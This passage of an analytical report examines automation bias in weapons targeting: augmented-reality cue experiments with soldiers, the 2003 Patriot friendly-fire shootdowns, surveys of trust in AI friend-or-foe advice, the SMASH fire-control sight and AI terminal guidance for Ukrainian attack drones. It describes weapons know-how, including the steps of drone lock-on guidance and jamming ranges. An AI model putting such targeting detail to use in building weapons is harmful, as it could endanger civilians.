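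| Wide screen, location cues | 86.8% | 97.2% | 75.3% | 52% |
| Headset, location cues | 75.3% | 96.8% | 49.0% | 55% |

The arrow's break-even point is very close to the 70% rule, but the other cues would still have helped at 60% accuracy. 70% is therefore a reasonable warning level, not a general law. The break-even point also depends on the user's skill, so a cue that helps a recruit could make an experienced scout less accurate. If the students had been right 80% of the time without help, and the other two figures had stayed the same, the arrow would have needed to be right 88% of the time to help.

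The calculation assumes that people follow a poor cue as readily as a good one. But people tend to trust an aid less when it errs more often, which lowers the break-even point. Warden also describes an earlier experiment by Yeh and Wickens in which unreliable cues narrowed attention less, possibly because people who distrusted the cue looked around more.

A more serious weakness is that the formula counts all mistakes equally. In the toy-block task, selecting the wrong block is no worse than missing the right one, but shooting a civilian is not equivalent to overlooking a fighter. If a commander regards wrong attacks as much worse than missed targets, the cue has to be more reliable than the table suggests.

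"Reliability" in these experiments means the share of cues that are right. By this measure, the software in the earlier example of 1,000 people is 15% reliable. If the students had followed a 15% reliable arrow as readily as they followed theirs, they would have been right in about a quarter of trials, compared with 65% on their own. People would probably learn to distrust such an arrow, but a soldier who has trained with plenty of targets and then patrols a village with very few might take a while to notice that the arrow has become less reliable.

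Misplaced marks also reduce reliability. Warden and colleagues spaced their objects so widely that the arrow could not point at a neighbour by accident, and they list such errors as a concern for real use. If software identifies the right person for 90% of its marks and the headset puts 80% of marks in the right place, 72% of marks are right on both counts, assuming the two kinds of error are independent. Testing the software and the display separately would overstate how reliable they are together.

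### Soldiers deciding whether to shoot

Two experiments at the US Army's Soldier Center come closer to the real decision than studies in which students search for toy blocks. Those students risk nothing by trusting an arrow, and they do not have to decide whether to kill anyone.

Gardony and colleagues (2022), in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, tested 41 active-duty male soldiers and analysed the results of 40. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and guarded a simulated checkpoint. In every trial, a figure in uniform approached from about 50 or 100 metres away, with civilians walking nearby. The soldier had to judge from the camouflage pattern whether the figure was friendly or enemy, and let him pass or shoot him. Some patterns were purely friendly or enemy, while others mixed the two in ratios as close as 51% to 49%. The soldier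 also had to report any civilian who appeared at a window.

The soldiers did the task under three conditions: without cues, with a yellow box around the figure, and with a soft yellow glow around him. To imitate the faults of real software, the program also marked a third of the civilians. On average, three or four of the civilians in view were marked, so only about one mark in four or five was on the man in uniform. The marks did not show whether he was a friend or an enemy.

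The cues made very little difference. They did not reduce identification errors or help the soldiers notice the approaching figure sooner. With the box, the soldiers decided when he was about 25 metres away, compared with 27.7 metres without a cue, which is less than a second later at his pace. They reported the civilian at the window 87.5% of the time overall, and neither cue clearly changed this.

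Such cues could still be harmful. Both tasks were so predictable that a cue could hardly make them easier, and any narrowing of attention was unlikely to show. The man in uniform always came from one of four places, and the civilian appeared in about 80% of trials, in one of four windows, and kept moving. The nuclear device in the experiment by Yeh and colleagues, by contrast, appeared in only one trial in ten. The soldiers may also have learned to ignore the cues because so many of the marks were false.

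Half of the figures were enemies, but the soldiers classified 58% as enemies, misjudging 31% of friendly figures and 15% of enemy ones. The nearly even mixtures inflate both error rates, since the soldiers were right only half the time on those. Even so, they tended to see an enemy when the pattern was unclear, and a box that only shows where someone is cannot correct that tendency.

One possible remedy is to show how likely the marked person is to be an enemy. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested this with 36 soldiers and analyzed data from 29. The task was much the same, but now the soldiers earned points, and an enemy had a small chance of shooting first. In one condition they saw only the box. In the others, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed a threat estimate from "100%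 friendly" to "100% enemy". An estimate of 75%, for example, filled three quarters of the bar or eight of the dots.

The program updated the estimate ten times a second, with some random variation. The estimate became more accurate and steadier as the figure came closer. A row that jumps between four and nine filled dots conveys more doubt than one that stays at eight, even to a viewer who knows no statistics.

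Neither display clearly reduced the overall number of errors, but the balance of errors changed for figures who wore a pure camouflage pattern and started 75 metres away, where it was hard to see. With only a box, the soldiers were wrong in about 18% of their "enemy" calls and 38% of their "friendly" calls. They were evidently more cautious about calling someone an enemy, which Gardony and colleagues attribute to their training. With the dots, the error rates were 33% and 37%. The bar also seemed to remove the difference, but one of its published error rates lies outside its own margin of error, so the result for the dots is safer to rely on.

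Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trust the estimate more when they cannot see the target well. This is plausible, but the estimate was also least accurate at the distance where targets were hard to see, and the extra trust seems to have come with more wrong "enemy" decisions. The margins of error are wide (6% to 34% with the box and 20% to 47% with the dots), so the size of the increase is very uncertain.

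A lower threshold in the soldier, rather than in the software, could explain such a change. A soldier who needs less evidence before saying "enemy" will stop more enemies but also shoot more friends. A cue can lower this threshold even if the soldier looks just as carefully as before, so the problem is different from a failure to check. In this experiment, however, a lower threshold alone should have made the "friendly" decisions more accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed. The soldiers may instead have been following an unreliable estimate. The data are too sparse to settle the question.

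The experiment also cannot show whether displaying uncertainty is better than hiding it. The soldiers with the bar or dots received both an assessment of the target and an indication of how certain it was, while the others received neither. Separating the two effects would require a third kind of display that labels the target "friend" or "enemy" without showing any uncertainty.

Time pressure may matter more than the display. The soldiers took 3.3 seconds on average to decide, compared with 15.7 seconds in the 2022 experiment. With pure camouflage patterns, their error rate was about 27%, compared with 6.6% in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different soldiers and differed in several other ways, including the distances, so the comparison is only suggestive. A programming error also delayed the distant figures by about a second, so the team left response times out of its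 analysis. The comparison still fits the concern that soldiers who have to act sooner will check less.

Even these two experiments lacked the fear, noise and fatigue of combat, which could make soldiers rely more on a cue or ignore it. The camouflage task also did not test the harder job of telling fighters from civilians, because every figure in uniform was a soldier on one side or the other.

### Which designs reduce the harm, and at what cost

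The icon offered the clearest protection against a wrong cue of the designs in these experiments. It made students compare the object in front of them with a picture instead of a fading memory. Searches with the icon took about 15 seconds longer than with the arrow, and longer than with no cue. Based on the figures in the table above, the arrow would produce more correct answers overall when cues are right 83% of the time, but the icon would produce more when cues are right less than about 77% of the time. The icon also requires a picture of the particular target, which a soldier may have for a vehicle he has been told to find but not for an unknown gunman.

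Earlier research on still images had suggested that the soft glow would guide the eye with less risk of narrowing attention. In the 2022 experiment, which used a moving scene, soldiers found the glow more frustrating than having no cue, and several reported eye discomfort. There was also a hint that it narrowed attention. With the glow, soldiers reported 81% of the civilians who appeared while the soldiers were looking at the man in uniform, compared with 90% of those who appeared regardless of where the soldiers were looking. Gardony's team had given the glow a grainy texture to imitate the limited resolution of current headsets, and this may have made it flicker. A better display might make a soft glow more comfortable.

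Two cues at once can speed up a search. In Warden's headset experiment, combining a general direction with a mark at the exact location cut the average time to 4.0 seconds, from 4.8 with the exact mark alone. The general cue showed students which way to turn when the target was outside the display. It did not speed up searches on the wide screen, where they could see everything. The second cue also didn't prevent mistakes, because when the cues were wrong, both pointed at the same wrong object. Across Warden's three experiments, pairs of cues slightly increased the tendency to follow wrong ones.

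Making a cue less precise did not clearly help either. When the automation was wrong, students wearing the headset made errors in about 47% of trials with three single cues: a line drawn to the object, an arrow showing the general direction, and a minimap. Any differences among the cues were too small to be reliable.

Whether a mark is attached to the world or fixed on the display may also matter. Yeh and colleagues report that people found the nuclear device more often when the symbols moved with the scene. But the difference was statistically reliable only in trials with an uncued soldier, so it does not show that attaching a cue to its target keeps the cue from narrowing attention. A mark drawn over a target can also hide details. In the same experiment, participants took slightly longer to tell friend from foe when the sighting mark lay on top of the object, though this result was only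 marginal. Drawing the box around the person, as Gardony's team did, is an easy way to avoid the problem.

Combining the arrow's speed with the icon's picture is promising. In Warden's headset experiment, when the cues were always right, students took 8.9 seconds with the icon alone and 3.1 seconds when a line also led them to the object. Their error rate fell from 17% to 1.5%. But she left the icon out of her analysis of wrong cues in that experiment, so these results do not show whether students would still use the picture to check after a line had led them to the wrong object.

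## Friend or foe: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and later identification experiments

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the operators believed they were facing an enemy missile. Unlike the volunteers in the headset experiments, the operators thought that if they ignored the warning, they or the troops they were protecting might die.

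In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each attack, while in automatic mode the operator can only intervene to stop one. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly, and the Army at first told its units not to use automatic mode. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot, writes that this changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step.

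### The British Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, the pilot had just begun to descend and was at almost 18,000 feet. The descent matched the rules Patriot's computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

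The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) request and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired in self-defence, which their rules of engagement allowed, and their missile killed both men in the aircraft.

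The crew had very little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simple form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. It could query aircraft in the encrypted Mode 4, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not show. The inquiry counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have disabled both modes.

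The battery's firing mode is uncertain. The ministry's summary says that the crew launched the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode. Hawley writes that commanders' later changes to their procedures let batteries "remain" in automatic mode, which suggests that batteries were already using it. The summary calls the battery's operation "autonomous", but here the word means that the battery was working apart from its battalion, not that it fired by itself.

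### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to "ready". Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a second look before each attack.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to its aircraft carrier from near Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the battery and the troops it was defending were under attack. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre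 ordered two missiles to be launched.

Hawley instead writes that radar interference had created a false missile track, and that the interceptor's seeker, finding no missile, locked on to White's aircraft. (In an earlier report he had described the F/A-18 as misclassified.) He also writes that the tactical director at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this or did not remember it under pressure.

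The Army's inquiry is classified, so outsiders cannot settle these differences. In either version, the second battery's report was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two Patriot batteries could easily make the same error. They presumably classify tracks by the same rules, and interference may affect both.

### In what sense a human decided

If the ministry's account is right, the crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision to fire themselves, and they had a minute in which they could have held fire. But the symbol and the missing IFF reply both indicated a missile, and the crew had access to almost no evidence against that, so automation bias alone explains little of their decision. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been a lot to ask of people who thought a missile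 was about to hit them.

In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the director gave an order to get ready, and earlier choices about the automatic mode turned it into an attack, though nobody decided to attack at that moment. Commanders had added a human step as a safeguard, but the person in charge of it misunderstood its effect.

Operators can also abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board thought there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight, and Central Command decided that the case did not warrant disciplinary action.

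In another incident in the same war, a crew left their battery on automatic while they took cover, so no operator was watching the screen. The battery's radar wrongly identified an American F-16 as an enemy and targeted it, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The F-16 fired on the battery, but nobody was hurt.

### What the inquiries blamed

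Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to its faulty IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The RAF's inquiry accepted that an IFF reply would have prevented the attack, but listed seven other contributory factors. Five of the eight factors concerned Patriot: its classification rules, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, isolation, and IFF procedures. The other three were the aircraft's IFF, its route planning, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

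The classification rules were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. Broad rules, like a low threshold in recognition software, produce more false alarms.

A missing IFF reply is good evidence of an enemy only if friendly aircraft nearly always answer. Suppose missiles never answer and 1 friendly aircraft in 100 fails to. Silence then multiplies the odds that a target is a missile by 100. If 1 friendly aircraft in 10 fails to answer, silence multiplies those odds by only 10. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An Army briefing seen by Government Executive reported that aircraft transponders had jammed in earlier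 tests when too many requests reached them at once.

Friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, which made every weakness worse. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. According to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, American batteries made 11 engagements, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft. They therefore shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000, but 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft.

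The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) says that Patriot destroyed all nine ballistic missiles and undoubtedly saved many lives. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. These successes gave crews no reason to trust a warning of an anti-radiation missile, because the only supposed anti-radiation missile among the 11 engagements was the Tornado.

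The RAF's inquiry found that crews had nevertheless been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust Patriot, and that this training did not focus on false alarms. The Army's inquiry, as quoted in Hawley's 2007 report, criticised "rote drills" that left little room for judgement. According to the briefing seen by Government Executive, 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened operators' ability to keep track of all the aircraft around them.

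Hawley diagnoses automation bias but warns against blaming the operators too much. Tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but developers did not fully correct the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more weight on development, attributing the computer's failure to a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors. Ding argues that a better organisational culture would not have prevented that failure.

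Each explanation accounts for only part of what happened. Better training might have made the crew that shot down the Tornado hesitate, but they still could not have seen the surrounding air traffic. Better classification software would have helped them more, but it would not have shown the director in the second incident what his order would do.

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this in effect took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval. No more missiles came after the rule took effect. The Army later improved its communications and software and taught operators how to question a classification, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short.

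Such shootdowns still happen. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in an apparent case of friendly fire, and both aviators ejected safely, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

### Testing friend-or-foe decisions in surveys

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones with the help of advice. The samples were representative in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and covered city dwellers in China and Russia. In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university (*What is Human in Judgment?*,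 2026).

Participants learned to recognise an aircraft by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft from partly hidden pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer.

The researchers randomly varied three things: whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the survey described this adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and whether the recommendation was right or wrong. About half of the recommendations were wrong. In some rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

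To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used only the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

| | Young public sample | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
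| Did not switch to a right answer that the AI gave, share of all rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% look low partly because they include rounds when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people in the public sample switched to its answer almost one time in five, and cadets about one time in twelve. These estimates adjust for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

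Even these figures understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because with two possible answers, only people whose first answer was right could switch to a wrong one. If people did as well in the test as in practice, the public sample gave up a right answer in roughly a third of the cases where wrong advice contradicted it, and the cadets did so in about a tenth.

But the public sample scored barely above chance in the practice rounds. People who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice, so some of this switching may have been sensible. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap between the groups, although five rounds measure skill only roughly.

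The experiment also provides little evidence that people trust a machine more than a person. The public sample changed their answers in 12.1% of rounds with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice, while the cadets did so in 6.5% and 6.1%. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, but the cadets still switched much less than the public.) In these two groups, much of what looks like automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice. In the full nine-country sample, the adviser's description did affect switching, and people were especially likely to switch when the adviser was described as well tested.

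### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable. In air defence, it could mean ignoring a warning of a real missile.

In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Ding includes the shootdown among accidents to which choices in software development contributed. Both can be right if the system had the correct information but presented it badly. A crew may therefore seem to have distrusted a machine when they never properly understood its display.

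The survey's figures for algorithm aversion are hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and that cadets did so as often as the public. But the totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the participant's answer already matched the advice. Someone who answers correctly, receives matching advice and keeps the answer has rejected nothing, but is probably still counted as averse. If such cases were not counted, a figure of about 45% would mean that people rejected correct advice nine times out of ten, because the advice was correct in about half of the rounds.

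Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that a person may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI. A fairer measure would count only rounds in which the person was wrong and the AI was right. Until someone publishes that figure, it is unclear whether the cadets avoided automation bias by judging advice better or just by changing their minds less often.

Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing testing, while the public sample hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had randomised the advice, so the cadets were responding to a label and the well-tested adviser was no more accurate. Trusting such a label is reasonable if the tests resemble the conditions of use, but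 risky if, as with Patriot, a good record against one kind of target leads people to trust warnings about another.

### Does training or knowledge of AI help?

The cadets knew more about AI than the public sample and had more experience with it, but they were also warier of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while more of the public sample agreed than disagreed. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military decision-making, which might explain the difference.

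The evidence for this is indirect. When Kahn and colleagues controlled for knowledge, familiarity and experience, West Point participants still made fewer errors, but scores on those three measures had no reliable effect. In the full nine-country survey, automation bias did vary with people's AI background. Kahn and colleagues compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. A short introduction to AI could therefore increase misplaced trust before further study reduces it.

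Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. West Point selects its students, and the cadets who volunteered for the survey may have been more careful than other cadets. All of them were training to be American officers, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues think this delay matters little, but people who have seen a chatbot present an error as fact may trust AI advice less.

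The Patriot crews show that the content of training matters as much as its amount. The RAF's inquiry described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but their training had taught them to trust the system. Practice at recognising false alarms would have helped them more than extra drills of the same kind. Hawley recommends giving operators difficult cases so that they learn when to trust the system and when to check it.

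### What incidents and surveys can each show

The 2003 incidents showed that a shipment of radios, a missing set of codes and a hidden power failure could together make a friendly aircraft look like a missile, and that an order to get ready could cause a missile to be fired. No survey would have revealed either possibility. Incidents also show the effects of rank, procedures and fear. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", conditions that a survey can hardly imitate.

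Investigators study incidents in which something went wrong, so they rarely hear about crews that doubted the system's identification, waited and found that the target was an airliner. Two shootdowns therefore cannot show how often operators correct the system, or whether people without it would have made fewer mistakes. A survey that randomly assigns wrong advice can count both good and bad decisions and measure the effect of that advice.

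Survey participants also committed to an answer about the aircraft before they saw any advice, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the computer's classification first and never formed a view of their own. People who haven't formed their own view are probably more likely to follow a wrong classification, so the cadets' low error rate may not apply to Patriot crews. The survey did not measure whether people miss a danger when the system gives no warning.

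Realistic exercises could supply some of the missing data. Hawley reports that operational tests of newer Patriot software still produced errors like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script. In such tests, real crews use real equipment and the testers know what every track is, so they could publish how often crews accept a false classification and how often they reject a true one.

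## Rifle sights and drones that finish an attack after a person marks the target

The Patriot crews of 2003 had to judge targets that a computer had already classified. Some newer weapons reverse this order, with a person marking the target and a machine completing the attack. They include rifle sights that time the shot and small drones that fly the last stretch to a target without their pilot. The drone may fly on its own for a minute or more, long enough for the situation to change a lot after the person marks the target.

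### A sight that chooses when to fire

The Israeli company Smart Shooter makes SMASH, a fire-control sight for ordinary rifles. As Wasserbly (2023) describes it, the software finds a possible target in the sight's view and draws a box around it. The shooter locks on with a switch near the front of the rifle, then holds the trigger. The rifle fires only when the sight is aligned for a hit.

A sight that times the shot helps most with small, fast targets. Suppose a drone 30 centimetres wide crosses the shooter's view at 15 metres a second, 200 metres away. A bullet takes about a quarter of a second to get there, and in that time the drone moves almost 4 metres. The shooter has to aim that far ahead of a target that spans less than a tenth of a degree of his view. The sight's software tracks the drone, works out how far ahead to aim and releases the shot when the rifle points there.

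In *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones*, Schogol (2026) quotes a company executive as saying that the user identifies the target, sometimes with guidance from a separate detection system, before locking on. The shooter can call off the attack by releasing the trigger. According to RTVI's Russian-language report *Прицел с интеллектом*, the shooter can also switch off the firing block and shoot as usual.

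The software predicts whether the bullet will hit but does not assess whether the shot is lawful. If a child runs up beside the marked person, the rifle will still fire once the aim is right, unless the shooter releases the trigger. But the sight blocks shots it predicts will miss, which may protect people near the target.

Armies buy SMASH mainly to shoot down small drones. These have no crew, so a wrong lock does less harm than it would if the target were a person. But the sight also works on ground targets, and it times a shot at a person in the same way.

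US special forces have tested the system in Syria since 2019, according to Task & Purpose. Forces in Israel, Britain, Germany and Australia also use the company's products, RTVI reports. The Jerusalem Post's *Smart Shooter secures $150m. contract for SMASH 2000LE counter-drone systems* reports that the US Army, Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps all signed contracts within twelve months.

Most of these orders were small. In March 2026 a Pentagon task force paid $6.1 million for just over 200 sights, or about $30,000 each. The Army's next contract was worth $10.7 million, and a follow-on order for the Marines came to $3.4 million (sUAS News, *Smart Shooter Receives Follow-on U.S. Marine Corps Contract for SMASH 2000LE*, 2026). The newest contract is much larger, allowing orders of up to $150 million (Swagath, *Smart Shooter secures counter-UAS contract from JIATF-401*, 2026). At the March price,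 that maximum would buy about 5,000 sights.

### How often the sight hits

The available hit rates come from the maker, Smart Shooter. A former chief executive said that the weapon would fire only when it was a "guaranteed hit", but the company's sales brochure, *SMASH 3000* (2026), gives a first-shot hit rate of 80% against moving targets at 100 metres, for both a trainee and an experienced shooter standing without support. With an ordinary red-dot sight, the two rates were 20% and 0%. The brochure labels these "sample test results". All the percentages are multiples of 20, so they could come from as few as five shots per shooter with each sight.

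A Dutch army trial provides a larger sample. Over two days of harsh weather in Austria, soldiers fired at 67 drones up to 200 metres away and hit them all, with no more than three locked shots each. These figures, too, come from the maker, according to Shephard Media's *Dutch troops conduct more SMASH C-UAS trials*. Because soldiers could fire up to three shots per drone, they could hit every drone even if some shots missed. If each shot independently has an 80% chance of hitting, the chance of missing a drone three times is 0.2³, or 0.8%, and the chance of hitting all 67 drones is 0.992⁶⁷, or about 58%. With a 60% chance per shot, the chance of hitting them all would be only about 1%. If the maker reported the trial accurately, the result therefore fits the brochure's 80% quite well.

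*Fire Control-Enabled Rifle Sight Tested by US Army* (Ball, 2020) describes a comparison at Aberdeen Proving Ground in which the US Army fired thousands of rounds with SMASH. The Army could settle the matter with the results, which do not appear to be public.

### The same sight on a remote station

Smart Shooter also sells the Hopper, a remote-controlled weapon station that uses the same fire-control technology. It mounts on a tripod or a vehicle and lets its operator stay at a safe distance. American and British soldiers recently tested handheld, vehicle-mounted and remotely operated SMASH systems, according to Calibre Defence.

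A rifle shooter has to keep the weapon pointed close to the target, and the attack ends if he turns away. On a remote station, motors turn the gun, so tracking software can keep it on the target without the operator's effort. The operator still selects the target and orders the gun to fire, but does little else.

A remote operator sees less than a rifleman because he depends on cameras and a working link. A rifleman can look over his sight, hear someone shout and notice people at the edge of his view. But nobody is shooting at the operator, so he may be able to wait, zoom in or ask a colleague, which makes more precautions feasible.

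A remote station is also much easier to turn into an autonomous weapon than a handheld rifle, because a software update cannot make a rifle aim itself. A station that already detects, tracks, aims and times the shot needs only a program to choose a target and give the order to fire.

Militaries have reason to take that step because drones can attack in groups. At a live-fire event in Poland in August 2025, soldiers used BLADE, a US Army system on an armoured vehicle, to shoot down drones at 500 to 800 metres. *BLADE Cuts Down Drones During Project Flytrap 4.0* (Rider, 2025) reports that it hit a second drone within seconds of the first. An operator who must approve a new target every few seconds can hardly examine each one. Approving targets with so little scrutiny would be unacceptable if they were people, though it may be acceptable for drones.

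### How a drone completes its flight

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone wears goggles that show the view from its camera. Many of these drones carry explosives and crash into their target. They often lose their radio link just before impact. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by a Washington think tank, explains that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

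Terminal guidance lets the drone finish without the link. CSIS describes how this works with VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system:

1. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission to activate the targeting function.
2. He flies the drone to the area and searches for a target on the video, with an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen.
3. Once he has confirmed the target by eye, he switches on the lock.
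4. The onboard computer takes over the controls and steers towards the point he selected.
5. If the link still works, he can make small corrections, for example towards the thinnest armour on a tank. If it fails, the drone continues alone.

A rival module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs about $50 to $100 and consists of a camera and a small computer board. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target. One algorithm then follows the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps adjusting the target's outline. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) notes that narrow, predictable tasks such as terminal guidance need little computing power, which helps explain the low price.

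Without such guidance, a jammed drone may fall with its explosives, perhaps near people nobody meant to attack. A lock can therefore make an attack safer as well as more effective, if the drone stays on the right target.

### How many drones have it, and how well it works

CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. A 2025 assessment quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* found that neither side was using AI drones at scale. Numbers have since grown, and according to DroneXL (2026), the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics has supplied more than 50,000 guidance modules and another firm, X-Drone, more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons. Their combined total of more than 80,000 is still a small share of the several million drones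 Ukraine makes each year. Trench Art reports that in 2026 the technology also spread to fixed-wing drones that strike further behind the front.

Frontline operators told CSIS that most missions by cheap FPV drones have only a 10% to 15% chance of success, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30% to 50%. CSIS puts the rate with autonomous navigation at around 70% to 80%. The average number of drones needed for each success is 1 divided by the success rate, so a unit needs about eight drones at 12% and between one and two at 75%, which agrees with CSIS's figures for drones used per target.

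These rates come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial. Units may also have kept the new modules for their best crews or for easier targets. For a skilled pilot, the success rate would rise from 30–50% to 70–80%, a large gain but far smaller than in the headline comparison. CSIS writes that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, although its own ranges would usually imply a larger increase.

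Results from makers' tests are even better. All of the first ten launches with The Fourth Law's module hit their targets, according to RBC-Ukraine, which cites Le Monde. But ten flights are weak evidence of a near-perfect hit rate, since a module with a true hit rate of 75% would hit all ten targets about 6% of the time.

Reports disagree about moving targets. VGI-9 can supposedly hit vehicles travelling at up to 80 kilometres an hour, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that such drones could not yet hit moving trucks. Different products and conditions may explain the disagreement. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, told CEPA that trees confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators have to check the targets it locks onto.

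None of these success rates measures how often a drone hits something other than what the pilot marked. CSIS notes that operators rely on a strike within a "reasonable impact radius", so the figures may not distinguish a direct hit from a close one. A strike could easily count as a success even if the drone had switched to a neighbouring truck.

### What can change before impact

NORDA's early modules could guide a drone for 400 metres. By the summer of 2025, the fifth version of the software had extended this to 2,000 metres. The table is based on assumed speeds of 20 metres a second for a drone and 1.5 metres a second for a person walking.

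| Weapon | Distance covered without a human | Time | How far a person can walk meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle bullet | 200 m | about 0.25 s | less than half a metre |
| Drone, early module | 400 m | 20 s | 30 m |
| Drone, 2025 software | 2,000 m | 100 s | 150 m |

The pilot can watch and override the guidance as long as the link holds, but if it fails straight after the lock, nobody can call off the attack. Locking on from further away lets pilots avoid the jamming but lengthens the period in which they might have no control.

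If the marked target is an army truck and it stops beside a bus full of civilians, the attack may become disproportionate. A pilot with a working link to the drone would have to consider calling off the attack. The guidance software keeps steering the drone toward the truck, which may be even easier to hit now that it has stopped.

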